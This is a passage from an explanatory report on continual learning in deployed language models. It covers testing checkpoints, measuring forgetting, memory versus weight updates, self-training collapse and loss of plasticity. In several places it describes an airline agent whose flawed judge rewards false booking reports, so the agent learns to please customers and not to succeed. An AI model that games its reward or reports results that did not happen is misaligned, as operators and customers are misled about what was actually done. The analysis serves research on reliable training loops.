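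| Lower learning rate | Nothing extra | More steps | SFT may not reach the target accuracy |
| LoRA | Nothing extra | May learn less | Long or aggressive training |
| One pass of SFT on a fresh log | An accurate filter | Frequent rounds | Answers the model never gives |
| RL | A reliable reward | Several new answers per request | Loopholes in the reward; distant targets |
| On-policy replay | Old requests and a scorer that works without the user | Answering old requests again | Confident mistakes |
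| Self-distillation | Good examples or informative feedback | A second set of probabilities | Unstable teachers; tasks that need a large change |

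## Testing a new checkpoint and deciding what to do with it

Even a careful update can make the model worse, so the operator has to test each new checkpoint before releasing it, as Cursor does. Tests of the original model don't establish how the updated one behaves. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference keynote, points out that many methods for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single model that stays the same.

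### What to measure

Testing should start with the task the operator wanted to improve. The test requests should come from conversations the training program never used, and preferably from different customers, since one customer's near-identical requests could otherwise end up in both the training and test sets.

Abilities that the log doesn't cover need separate tests. Nobody can test every ability, so it makes sense to concentrate on those most at risk. After a round of fine-tuning on requests about vouchers for cancelled flights, these would include handling claims for lost luggage and requests in languages that rarely appear in the log.

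Safety tests should include harmful requests that resemble the training data, since the models that Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned often behaved well except on prompts like that. They should also include harmless requests that sound alarming, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. Tests can easily miss rare failures, so even if a checkpoint refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test, its true rate of unsafe answers could still be as high as 1%, at the 95% confidence level.

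The operator also needs a small set of verified outcomes that never enter the log. The judge that filters the log can't replace them. The airline's judge accepts 50% of real booking changes and 90% of false reports. If the agent's share of false reports rose from 40% to 60%, the judge's approval rate would rise from 66% to 74%, and the agent would seem to have improved. Checking the database after 200 test bookings would show its real success rate falling from 60% to 40%, a drop about four times the standard error (the typical size of a chance error in the measurement). If the test bookings leak into the log, a later checkpoint may pass because it has memorised them.

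### How averages hide forgetting

Suppose that, on a test of 1,000 questions, a new checkpoint misses 60 that the old one got right and gets 50 right that the old one missed. The average score falls by only one percentage point, but the 50 new correct answers don't help a customer who relied on one of the 60 that were lost.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore count the two changes separately. For a test of $N$ questions, they define forgetting $F$ and backward transfer $BT$ as

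$$F = \frac{\text{right before, wrong after}}{N}, \qquad BT = \frac{\text{wrong before, right after}}{N}$$

The average score changes by $BT - F$, which is $-1$ point in the example, while $F$ is 6%.

Guessing inflates both numbers on multiple-choice tests. Two models that answer yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would show 25% forgetting between them, although neither knew anything. With $k$ options, a guessing model gets one answer right for every $k-1$ it gets wrong, so a model with accuracy $a$ owes about $(1-a)/(k-1)$ of its score to luck. Harmon and colleagues estimate the forgetting due to chance as

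$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}})$$

and subtract it from $F$. Suppose accuracy on four-option questions drops from 80% to 70%, with 10% of the answers newly wrong and none newly right. About 6.7% of the questions were lucky guesses at first, and 30% of the later answers are wrong. The formula subtracts 2 points and leaves 8% (the paper gives about 6% for this example, which doesn't match its own formula).

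The correction is probably too small. It assumes that a lucky guess is no more likely to turn wrong than any other answer, but a model that guesses again among four options will be wrong three times out of four. If an unchanged model scores 80% and guesses afresh in each test when it doesn't know the answer, about 5% of its answers will turn from right to wrong. The formula would subtract only 1.3 points, leaving 3.7 points of apparent forgetting. An operator can get a better baseline by testing the old checkpoint twice and counting how many answers change. This also works for open-ended questions, where there is no $k$.

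Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 trained models with the checkpoints they came from, using 12 public benchmarks.

| Training stage | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| More pretraining on code or maths | Low to moderate | Low |
| Instruction tuning | Low to moderate, worst in culture and knowledge | Moderate, mainly in maths |
| Reasoning training of a base model | Mostly low, worst in culture and knowledge | Moderate to high in maths and logic |
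| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | Low | Low |
| The same with much data | Mixed | Mixed |

Much of the research on continual learning reports more forgetting than this. However, the developers of these models could choose their training data, and each comparison covers one stage of training rather than a long series of rounds. The breadth of the data also mattered. The OpenThinker models, trained on a broad mix, showed low to moderate forgetting, while the OpenCodeReasoner models, trained on a narrower mix, showed a lot. One company's customer log is probably closer to the narrower mix.

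Some of the forgetting came from the format of the answers. Some models gave a number when the test required an option letter, or buried the answer in Python code, and the scoring program could mark these answers wrong. An operator should therefore read a sample of the newly wrong answers before deciding what to do with the checkpoint. A few replayed examples may fix a format problem, but they are less likely to restore lost knowledge.

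### How many questions a test needs

If the old and new checkpoints each answer a different set of 1,000 questions, and both get about 70% right, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{1000}} \approx 0.020$$

or about 2 points. A real loss of 1 point would usually go unnoticed. If every round cost 1 point, the model would lose 20 points in twenty rounds, and each test along the way could look normal.

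Giving both checkpoints the same 1,000 questions removes the luck of which questions came up. Only questions whose result changes now add to the error. With 6% newly wrong and 5% newly right, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{F + BT - (F-BT)^2}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.06 + 0.05 - 0.01^2}{1000}} \approx 0.0105$$

or about 1.05 points. Getting it down to 0.5 points takes about 4,400 questions. Even then, a real 1-point loss would reach the usual threshold of two standard errors only about half the time. Catching it four times out of five would take nearly 9,000 questions.

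Comparing each checkpoint with the original model, as well as with the previous checkpoint, can show losses that build up over several rounds. After four rounds that each lower accuracy by 1 percentage point, the model is 4 points below the original. If 9% of its answers are newly wrong since then and 5% are newly right, the standard error on 1,000 questions is about 1.2 points, so the loss is more than three standard errors. The operator can store the original model's answers, so the extra comparison takes almost no compute. Comparing with the previous checkpoint is still useful for finding which round caused the loss.

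*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) keeps all such comparisons in one table. The entry $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy of checkpoint $i$ on the test for training stage $j$, and row 0 belongs to the original model. After $K$ stages, a common summary is

$$BWT = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\big(R_{K,j} - R_{j,j}\big)$$

the average change on each earlier stage since the model finished training on it. This summary can't reveal the loss of an ability that the original model had and no stage trained. To catch that, the operator has to add a column for the ability and compare the latest row with row 0.

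Testing more abilities also produces more false alarms. If an operator tests 20 abilities and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, a harmless update has a 64% chance of failing at least one test, assuming the tests are independent. Repeating a failed test on new questions identifies most of these false alarms. New questions also help when the operator has used the same test to choose among many checkpoints, because the checkpoints chosen will partly be those that happened to do well on the original questions.

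### Release, roll back or retrain

Most test results will be mixed, and keeping the old checkpoint can also do harm. If the airline has started paying some refunds as vouchers, the old checkpoint misinforms customers every day, which may justify accepting a small loss elsewhere. But a bad release also adds errors to the next fine-tuning log. Releasing the new checkpoint to a small share of customers first limits the harm and gives the operator some real outcomes to verify.

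Some evidence suggests that blocking bad updates helps. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) tested methods for improving agents over successive rounds on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Gains built up only when the improvement loop also guarded against regressions, where the agent gets worse at things it could already do.

Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint is the quickest remedy, and the operator already knows how that checkpoint behaves. But rolling back discards the good changes along with the bad, and it removes only the damage done since that checkpoint. If the decline began eight rounds ago, last week's checkpoint already has most of the damage. The data logged from the withdrawn checkpoint also remains, including its failures, so the operator should filter that log again, more strictly, or discard it.

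A compromise is to average the weights of the old and new checkpoints, which is called model merging. Harmon and colleagues found that merging doesn't reliably help. For two of the three models they tried, mixing in even a little of the base model hurt performance, severely in one case. They suggest their checkpoints may have been too far apart, so merging might work better between neighbouring rounds, where the weights have moved less.

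The most thorough option is to retrain the original checkpoint on all the accumulated data at once. The new model then starts without any damage to the weights from earlier rounds. The operator can also correct the old data before retraining. If it discovers in round 12 that the judge has been accepting false booking reports, it can remove them from all twelve logs. Rolling back to a checkpoint from before the false reports would also undo their effect, but the model would lose everything it had learned since.

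Retraining from the original checkpoint takes more compute as the logs accumulate. Over twenty rounds, retraining every time means training on 210 logs' worth of data, compared with 20 for ordinary updates. Retraining only in rounds 10 and 20, with ordinary updates in the other rounds, reduces the total to 48. Old logs also contain outdated answers, such as the airline's previous refund rule, and most of the accumulated data is off-policy for the original checkpoint. A long training run from the original can also cause forgetting.

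Some evidence favours training on everything together. In *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026), SFT on one task after another lowered a model's average on three general tests from 50.4 to 46.2, while SFT on all the tasks together left it at 51.0. On the trained tasks themselves, training together did no better than training in sequence, averaging 43.7 compared with 44.4. These results therefore support retraining from the original model more as a way to protect old abilities than as a way to learn new ones.

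### The argument over leaving the weights alone

The operator can also leave the weights unchanged and keep the lessons in the prompt, or in notes the model can look up. A sentence about vouchers in the airline agent's prompt could take effect the same day, and the operator could delete it just as quickly if it caused trouble. Whether this can replace training is part of a wider dispute about how AI could learn on the job.

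The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, calls continual learning a huge bottleneck. After perhaps a hundred hours of building tools for podcast production, Patel found that models did passable work but didn't improve with practice the way an employee would. Users can keep adjusting the prompt, but Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by dismissing each student at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next. Models picked up Patel's preferences within a session but lost them when it ended.

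Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of this but thought that fine-tuning could work more like human learning than Patel allowed. Greenblatt argued that people at work mostly notice what went well or badly and adjust, and that RL could do something similar. Models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples to learn from, but Greenblatt saw these as differences of degree. Companies could keep updating the weights of deployed models, but Greenblatt thought they didn't because it was a practical nuisance and would bring only a modest improvement without more research.

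Greenblatt's reply suggests that weight updates are feasible, but both weaknesses are serious in a loop that trains on its own log. The model judges its own work poorly, so wrong labels get through. It also needs many examples, which means more training steps and more chances to forget. In *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Forethought also expects AI to keep needing more data than people do for some time, until AI research itself produces more efficient learning algorithms.

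Patel later argued in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that if models will soon learn on the job, it is pointless to train so many skills into them beforehand, and if they won't, human-level AI isn't imminent.

*When Memories Get Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a model can learn on the job without new weights. After each task, the model would write a few short notes that always stay in its context (the text it can see at once), and longer documentation that it can open when needed. Suppose the context holds a million tokens, a task needs half of that, and ten tasks a day each add 1,000 tokens of notes. The notes would fill the remaining space in 50 days. By then, the post argues, a better model could take over the notes, shorten them and continue the work. Fine-tuned weights are harder to transfer because the operator has to repeat the training on each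 new base model. The post concedes that current models aren't very good at writing or using such notes, and its proposal for training them to do it better is untested.

### How well memory works so far

The benchmarks of 2026 support part of the case for memory. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, ran each system with and without its earlier experience on six series of tasks. One series asks 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names, which change halfway through. They measured the gain as

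$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score with experience} - \text{score without}}{\text{maximum score} - \text{score without}}$$

A system that improves from 40 to 55 out of 100 gains 15 of the 60 points it was missing, which counts as a gain of 25%. The best result was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history left in its context. With GPT-5.4, the full history gave a gain of 20.1% and cost about $18 a run. ACE, which has the model maintain a playbook of lessons, gave 8.6% and cost about $63. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems, although one such system, Mem0, matched it with GPT-5.4 at 20.2%. A common failure was sticking with an early wrong belief despite feedback. Asawa and colleagues didn't test any method that changes the model's weights.

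Agents usually do better with memory than without it. *SCLATE* (2026) tested ten models, and every memory set-up improved on the same agent without memory. But adding a separate memory system to an agent's built-in one lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found clearer differences between memory designs when later tasks were designed to reuse parts of earlier ones. In less controlled sequences, the gains from memory were often small, and memory sometimes made the agents worse.

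Experience may save time without improving the final result. Qin, Deng and colleagues (*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, 2026) gave five agents, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, series of related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. A quarter of the way through the allotted time, agents that kept their history led copies that started afresh by an average of 24.0 points. By the deadline the lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents were still ahead. For an airline's agent, though, finding the right answer sooner may be very useful.

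Long series of professional tasks remain hard for agents with frozen weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 tasks, each with five levels that build on one another. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second attempt after each failure. These scores depend on general ability as well as learning, so they don't measure how much the memory contributed.

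Memory can also decay in a way that resembles forgetting. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 visual puzzles that it could solve without any memory. The model went through the puzzles repeatedly and revised its written lessons after each one, with the correct solutions in view. By the tenth pass, it solved only 52.6% of them. When it wrote its lessons from all the puzzles at once, it still solved all 19.

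The decline also appeared in stronger agents that could edit and delete their own notes. The table shows their accuracy on a longer stream of such puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Best with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

Zhang and colleagues blame the repeated rewriting, which drops useful details and turns narrow lessons into general rules. Keeping raw records of past attempts worked about as well as the summarising methods they tested, or better. An operator who relies on memory should keep the original records and occasionally rebuild the notes from them, for much the same reason as retraining from the original checkpoint. The records will eventually outgrow the context, so some summarising is unavoidable.

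*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares prompt changes with weight updates by adapting Qwen3-8B to tool use, financial questions and biology in turn, with 500 training examples for each. GEPA, a method that rewrites the prompt after reviewing the model's mistakes, raised the finance score by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of the gain while adapting the prompt to biology. Of the eight methods, only a form of self-distillation, with the previous checkpoint as teacher, finished with all three scores at or above their starting points. However, that method had trouble replacing outdated facts, and online RL was better at learning what had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia.

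An operator can avoid part of GEPA's loss by keeping a separate prompt for each kind of request and switching between them. Qwen3-8B is also far smaller than the models in the memory benchmarks and may use written instructions less well. No comparable test has measured weight updates against memory in a frontier model over months of real use, so an operator choosing between them has to test both on its own verified outcomes.

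## What happens over many rounds

Over many rounds, forgetting and label noise make each other worse. A model that has forgotten something fails more often, so its log contains more failures, and the same filter lets more of them into the next training set.

### A toy model of the loop

A toy model with invented numbers can illustrate this. Let $s$ be the share of requests the model handles correctly, and $p$ the share of accepted examples that are correct (one minus the error share). In each round, training moves $s$ a fifth of the way towards $p$, on the assumption that a model that imitates its examples will end up succeeding about as often as they do. Forgetting costs two percentage points:

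$$s_{\text{next}} = s + 0.2\,(p - s) - 0.02$$

Suppose the model's success rate $s$ starts at 60% and the filter accepts 70% of successes and 10% of failures. About 91% of the accepted examples are then correct, so in the first round training adds 6.3 points, forgetting removes 2, and $s$ rises to 64.3%. It eventually settles near 88%, where training adds as much as forgetting removes.

A worse filter accepts 70% of successes and 56% of failures. Only 65% of the accepted examples are correct in the first round, so training adds about 1 point, while forgetting still removes 2. The table compares these two cases with two others, a perfect filter and a bad filter without forgetting.

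| Failures accepted | Forgetting per round | Start | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 2 points | 60% | 80% | 87% | 90% |
| 10% | 2 points | 60% | 76% | 83% | 88% |
| 56% | none | 60% | 65% | 70% | 100% |
| 56% | 2 points | 60% | 55% | 51% | 0% |

With the bad filter, the model improves slowly if it forgets nothing, because the accepted examples are always a little better than the log as a whole. With forgetting, it declines from any starting point. Training can offset a loss of 2 points only if $p$ is at least 10 points above $s$, and with this filter the gap never exceeds 5.6. The theory of RL with noisy rewards from Rad and colleagues would predict learning here because $J$ is positive (0.14), but it has no term for forgetting.

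The toy model also has a cliff. If $r$ is the filter's ratio $f/t$, the largest gap between $p$ and $s$ that the filter can produce is

$$\frac{1-\sqrt{r}}{1+\sqrt{r}}$$

and this falls below 10 points when $r$ rises above about 0.67. A filter just under that limit can hold the model at about 45%. One just over it lets the model fall to zero. An operator whose filter was slowly getting worse would therefore see a gradual decline, then a collapse.

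Filters can get worse without anyone changing them. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from stronger models. Its $f$ rose from 32% to 83%, which would put $r$ past the limit even if the verifier accepted every right answer.

### Self-judging for two weeks and for a year

Kongsilp ran the loop on real but very small language models. Each run of days and nights was a "life". Of the 127 lives, 115 were in the WebShop store and 12 were on a customer-service benchmark. The WebShop lives all used the smaller Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion weights. The score was the average reward on 50 test tasks, from 0 to 100, and the model started at about 13.

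The judge varied, and the table shows the average score with each one on day 14, usually over five lives. The separate reader's score comes from a later experiment with the same kind of simulated user.

| Judge | What it used | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|---:|
| True outcome | The store's own score for the purchase | 63 |
| Stated verdict | The kind of reaction the user chose, read without error | 42 |
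| Separate reader | The request and the user's reaction | 40 |
| The model itself | Its own steps and purchase | 27 |
| The model itself, with feedback | The same, plus the user's words | 23 |
| No training | Nothing | 14 |

At first, training models on their own judgments of their work was almost as effective as training them on true outcomes. By day 7, the self-judged models averaged 55, or 45 if they also saw the user's words, compared with 62 for those trained on true outcomes. All nine self-judged runs that finished fell below their day-7 scores within another week.

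More time didn't help. Kongsilp let five models that judged themselves with feedback continue for a year. They peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to their starting level by day 14 and ended the year at 5, with three of them at zero. The one model trained on true outcomes for a year stayed between 55 and 64 after its second week.

Changing the LoRA adapter didn't stop the decline either. Kongsilp tried halving the learning rate every four days, freezing the adapter every two days and starting a new one, and making each new adapter smaller. With these designs and the standard one, scores were 46 to 53 on day 7 and 26 to 38 on day 14. Protecting old weights is little use if the new training data is bad, and in the runs where the model judged its own work, 17% to 47% of the examples accepted for training were failures.

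Those failures may not explain the whole gap, because every judge except the true outcome also allowed retries, which added preference pairs for DPO. Kongsilp did not run the true-outcome judge with retries or the self-judge without them, so training on the extra pairs could account for part of the decline.

The models also learned a narrow skill, which was mostly to press "Buy Now". Before training, they bought something in only 19% of the test tasks and usually ran out of steps. After two weeks of training with the true outcome, they bought something in 99%, but the average reward per purchase had fallen from 67 to 63. In the lives that collapsed, the model had largely stopped buying, and a subtler skill might decay differently.

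### When users are polite about failure

The separate reader was another copy of Qwen3-0.6B, fine-tuned to interpret users' reactions and then frozen so that the shopping model's training could not change it. Its input did not include what the shopping model had bought. The first version accepted at most seven lessons in two weeks, compared with about 250 for the true outcome. Four of its five lives still ended between 34 and 59, so a few correct lessons were enough to teach the store's basic routine.

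That test used a simulated user who said plainly whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp then introduced users who behaved more like people, with Gemini writing their messages. When the model bought nothing, half of these users gave up, often politely. One shopper who wanted size 6.5 loafers for under $60 said that getting nothing was "perfectly fine" and thanked the assistant for trying. The second version of the reader gave this conversation the top score of 100.

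Three of the five lives learned from one to three such failures on the first night. Their scores fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered. The other two lives reached 55 and 57.

The third version scores a reaction only if it first classifies it as a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, down from 15.8%. But it also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. The test somewhat favours the new version, because its labelling guide contained an example almost identical to one of the give-ups that the old version had misclassified.

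With this stricter reader, four of five lives scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 scored with true outcomes. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up on the first night. The other four fell to between 36 and 44 by day 30 and to between 9 and 22 by day 60, about the same as with self-judging, even though only 2% to 10% of their lessons over the 60 days were failures.

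Kongsilp doesn't know why they faded. They had only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 for the true outcome. In the toy model, if having fewer lessons cut the pull of training from 0.2 to 0.02 while forgetting stayed at 2 points, even a perfect filter could not keep the model's performance up. But the first reader's lives had even fewer lessons and held their gains to day 14.

Replay is another possible explanation. The 150 examples replayed each night amount to roughly 40 to 50 lessons, which cover about two days at 20 lessons a day but about three weeks at two a day. The fading models therefore trained repeatedly on answers from much older versions of themselves. Chen, Razin and colleagues saw severe forgetting when they trained repeatedly on answers from before the model had changed. Kongsilp suggests limiting a true-outcome judge to two lessons a day, which would at least show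 whether scarcity is the cause.

### When users cannot see the result

The WebShop users always knew whether the purchase was right. In τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, the customer sees the conversation but not the database that records the agent's actions. Kongsilp ran 12 lives of 30 days on this benchmark, using models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. The models trained only on airline and retail requests, but the tests also covered telecom.

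The stricter reader was usually right that customers were sincerely thankful, but they were often thankful for something that hadn't happened. On a set of airline conversations from before any training, it accepted 6% of the successes and 30% of the failures, which is worse than accepting conversations at random. During the lives, about 80% of the lessons it accepted were failures.

The table shows the percentage of test tasks each model completed on day 0 and day 30, averaged over three lives.

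| Model and judge | Airline | Retail | Telecom (not practised) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.7B, true outcome | 28 → 35 | 11 → 6 | 32 → 10 |
| 1.7B, reader | 25 → 2 | 11 → 3 | 33 → 8 |
| 0.6B, true outcome | 32 → 32 | 5 → 5 | 32 → 12 |
| 0.6B, reader | 35 → 35 | 5 → 5 | 31 → 17 |

The larger model got much worse at airline requests when it was trained on examples selected based on customers' reactions, and interpreting those reactions more accurately could not have prevented the decline.

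Even filtering training examples by their true outcome didn't protect the model's other abilities. Every example kept was correct, but about three quarters came from airline conversations, where these small models succeeded most often. There were more than twice as many retail tasks as airline tasks, but they produced few successes. The 1.7B model got better at airline requests and lost most of its ability in telecom. A filter that accepts only successes can narrow a model in this way even if it makes no mistakes, because most of the examples it selects come from what the model already does well.

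These results come from few lives and small tests. Kongsilp treats changes of less than about 10 points as noise, a range that includes the drop in retail, and did not run a life without training for comparison. The telecom losses are harder to dismiss as noise, because scores fell in all six lives trained on true outcomes.

### What predicted a collapse

Across 97 WebShop lives, the share of failures among the lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the score on day 14. The correlation is partly circular, because a collapsed model produces only failures, which raise the share of failures among its lessons. It also reflects differences between kinds of judge more than differences among lives with the same kind of judge. Among the self-judged lives alone, the share of failures barely distinguished high scores from low ones.

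The first night gives a cleaner comparison because all the models started at about the same level. Of the 20 lives judged by a separate reader, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Twelve of the other 13 ended at 28 or above, and the exception never learned anything. The first night had at most six lessons, so one failure could make up much of the training.

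The toy model does not capture this danger because it works with averages, but it does suggest why the collapsed models did not recover. Even with the toy model's good filter, a model whose success rate falls below about 2% keeps getting worse because it produces too few successes to learn from. A single bad example is less of a danger to a company with thousands of examples a night, although a rare kind of request may still have only a few.

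All the users were simulated, and the models were tiny by current standards. A larger model may judge itself more accurately and decay more slowly, or not at all. The experiments best support the claim that a loop can look healthy for a week or two before it fails.

### Training on a model's own output

Research on model collapse covers a simpler case, in which models train on unfiltered text from earlier models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found that rare content disappears first. Later models drift towards a narrow range of outputs that may not look much like the original data.

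Rare answers can disappear by chance alone. If an answer has a probability of 0.1%, there is a 37% chance that it won't appear among 1,000 samples. A model that perfectly copied those samples would never give that answer, and neither would later models trained on its outputs. Training errors cause more answers to disappear.

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They had it continue each passage, trained the next generation on the continuations, and repeated the process. The models got worse at predicting the original text. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, they got only slightly worse.

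Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that these experiments had discarded too much data. They trained small language models on children's stories, generated a new set of stories from each model, and either replaced the old data or added to it. Replacing the data made each generation worse, but keeping all of it, including the original stories, prevented the decline.

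They also proved a version of this for linear models. Suppose each round adds one unit of error when new data replaces the old. The total after 20 rounds is 20. If the data accumulates, the new batch in round $i$ is only $1/i$ of the total, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks to $1/i^2$:

$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots < \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

The total therefore stays below 1.64 however long the process runs. More data alone does not keep the total bounded. If each round replaces everything with an equally large set of purely generated data, the terms become $1/i$ and the sum grows without limit, though slowly. Accumulation also worked less well for a model that generated faces, whose error still rose slowly and whose images lost details such as glasses.

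In a deployed model's log, unlike in these experiments, real people write the requests and only the answers come from the model. The filter also affects the result. Kongsilp's replay kept only the most recent examples, which is close to replacing the data, but the life judged by true outcomes maintained its score for a year while training on its own answers.

New outside information can help even when it isn't labeled. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) studies a process that estimates the mean and spread of a normal distribution from an accumulating mix of real and generated data, without labels to tell them apart. The estimates converge to the true values if each batch contains a fixed share of real data, however small.

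If less than half of each batch is generated, the mean converges as fast as it would with only real data, but a larger generated share slows it down. When 90% is generated, the equations imply that halving the squared error of the mean takes about 32 times as many rounds. If human corrections make up only a small share of each batch, an operator would have to wait a long time for them to fix a model. A log in which the model wrote every answer contains no real answers, so new information about what is correct has to come from users' reactions or verified outcomes.

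*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) combines accumulation with outside checking. Each round, the method generates new instructions, has a strong labeller answer them, and fine-tunes the same base model on everything collected so far instead of continuing from the latest checkpoint. It depends on a labeller more reliable than the model.

### When an imperfect verifier is enough

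A filter doesn't have to be perfect to improve a model. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, analyse a classifier with two possible labels that trains on generated labels after a verifier has filtered them. With unlimited data, the classifier becomes perfectly accurate if the original share of wrong labels is below

$$p_\star = \frac{1}{1 + f/t}$$

and learns the exact opposite of the truth if the share is above it. The formula means that most of the accepted labels must be right. For the toy model's good filter, the limit is 87.5% wrong labels. For the bad one it is 55.6%.

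Feng and colleagues' classifier would therefore become perfect after one round with the bad filter, even if 40% of its labels were wrong, while the toy model declines. They differ because the classifier always gives the most common label, while the toy model copies the proportions in its data, including the errors. The toy model also forgets, and the classifier trains for only one round.

Experiments by Feng and colleagues show why an outside check is valuable. A network that computed properties of matrices gave the right answer 20% of the time with its normal method. When it listed 50 candidates, at least one was right 60% of the time, but the candidate to which it assigned the highest probability was right only 19% of the time. A stronger model isn't always a better judge, though. Using the newer Llama 3 to select among summaries written by the language model Llama 2 gave worse results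 than using Llama 2 itself.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, extend the theory to many rounds and reach a less comfortable conclusion. Their verifier has its own, possibly mistaken, idea of the truth and accepts examples that roughly agree with it. Each round brings the model closer to the verifier's idea, $\theta_c$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta_k - \theta_c\|^2 \le \rho^{2k}\, \mathbb{E}\,\|\theta_0 - \theta_c\|^2 + \text{sampling noise}$$

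Here $k$ is the number of rounds and $\rho$ is below 1. Suppose the right value is 10, the verifier's value is 11 and the model starts at 6. If $\rho$ is 0.8 and there is no noise, the model passes 10 after about seven rounds and ends up at 11. Its error first falls from 4 to almost zero, so tests in the early rounds would look excellent, but the error then grows to 1.

In this theory, a stricter verifier makes the model converge faster to the same result, so strictness can't correct a wrong criterion for success. If the airline's judge gives high scores to pleasing reports, raising its threshold may only make the agent learn to please customers sooner.

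Yi and colleagues tested this with a program that draws handwritten digits. It started from 500 real images and trained for 40 rounds on its own filtered output. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the program's error score fell to 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a program trained on all 60,000. With weaker verifiers, it stopped improving early or got worse. A small language model that wrote news summaries also improved for several rounds and then levelled off. Its verifier compared each summary with a human-written one, which an operator working from a log doesn't have.

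Even with an accurate reward, training can make a model's answers less varied. Rad and colleagues' theory of GRPO predicts that when several answers are right, the one that was most likely at the start eventually replaces the others, and that training can't produce a right answer to which the model gives zero probability. Over many rounds, a model could become more reliable on common requests while losing alternative approaches that some users need.

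### How small biases grow

Rare answers can also disappear because of how the operator generates text. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give the example of photos of female health workers who could be either doctors or nurses. If two thirds of the training labels are "nurse" and the photos don't show which label is right, a program that always gives the likeliest label will label every photo "nurse". Those labels then enter the next training set and make the imbalance worse. A program that samples labels in proportion to the training data keeps the share of "nurse" labels at two thirds.

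Lowering the temperature has the same effect, but milder. At a temperature of 0.5, a two-thirds majority becomes 80% of the answers. If the next model trains only on those answers and also runs at 0.5, the share rises to 94%, and one round later to 99.6%. An operator who lowers the temperature to avoid occasional errors may therefore make both the log and the next model less varied.

Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on how far a bias can grow when the data accumulates. Suppose each round adds $m$ examples labelled by people and $k$ labelled by the model, and training shifts the bias by at most $\delta$ relative to its data. The total shift then never exceeds

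$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

If people label one in ten of the new examples and $\delta$ is 1 percentage point, the limit is 10 points. With no human labels, the formula gives no limit. The proof assumes that the mix of requests stays the same, which is unlikely in a service whose users adapt to what the model does well.

In one set of experiments, gender bias grew when a model was repeatedly trained on its own labels for photos of people doing different activities. A language model trained on its own text became more toxic and repetitive, but it was much more stable when it sampled its text than when it searched for the most likely continuation. Filtering could remove some of the toxic text, but a filter that checks one answer at a time won't detect a skew in the log as a whole.

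### Losing the ability to learn

A network that trains for long enough may also become worse at learning anything new. Researchers call this loss of plasticity.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image networks on thousands of pairs of categories, one pair after another. The tasks didn't get harder. On early pairs, the networks classified up to 88% of new pictures correctly. By the 2,000th pair, they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse. In another test, a simulated ant got better at walking for about three million time steps and then got steadily worse, although its surroundings hadn't changed. Many units in its network had stopped responding.

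Training with Adam made the problem worse, while penalising large weights reduced it. The most effective remedy was continual backpropagation, which resets a tiny fraction of the least-used units to random values at each step, so the network always has some fresh units to learn with.

Larger models seem to lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things, later than smaller ones. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) trained GPT-style models with 5 to 314 million weights on a series of languages and periodically tested how well they could learn Vietnamese. Models of every size eventually got worse at it. The decline came later in larger models, but the delay grew more slowly than the number of weights. Plasticity also declined when the mix of languages stayed constant, so abrupt changes of task aren't the only cause.

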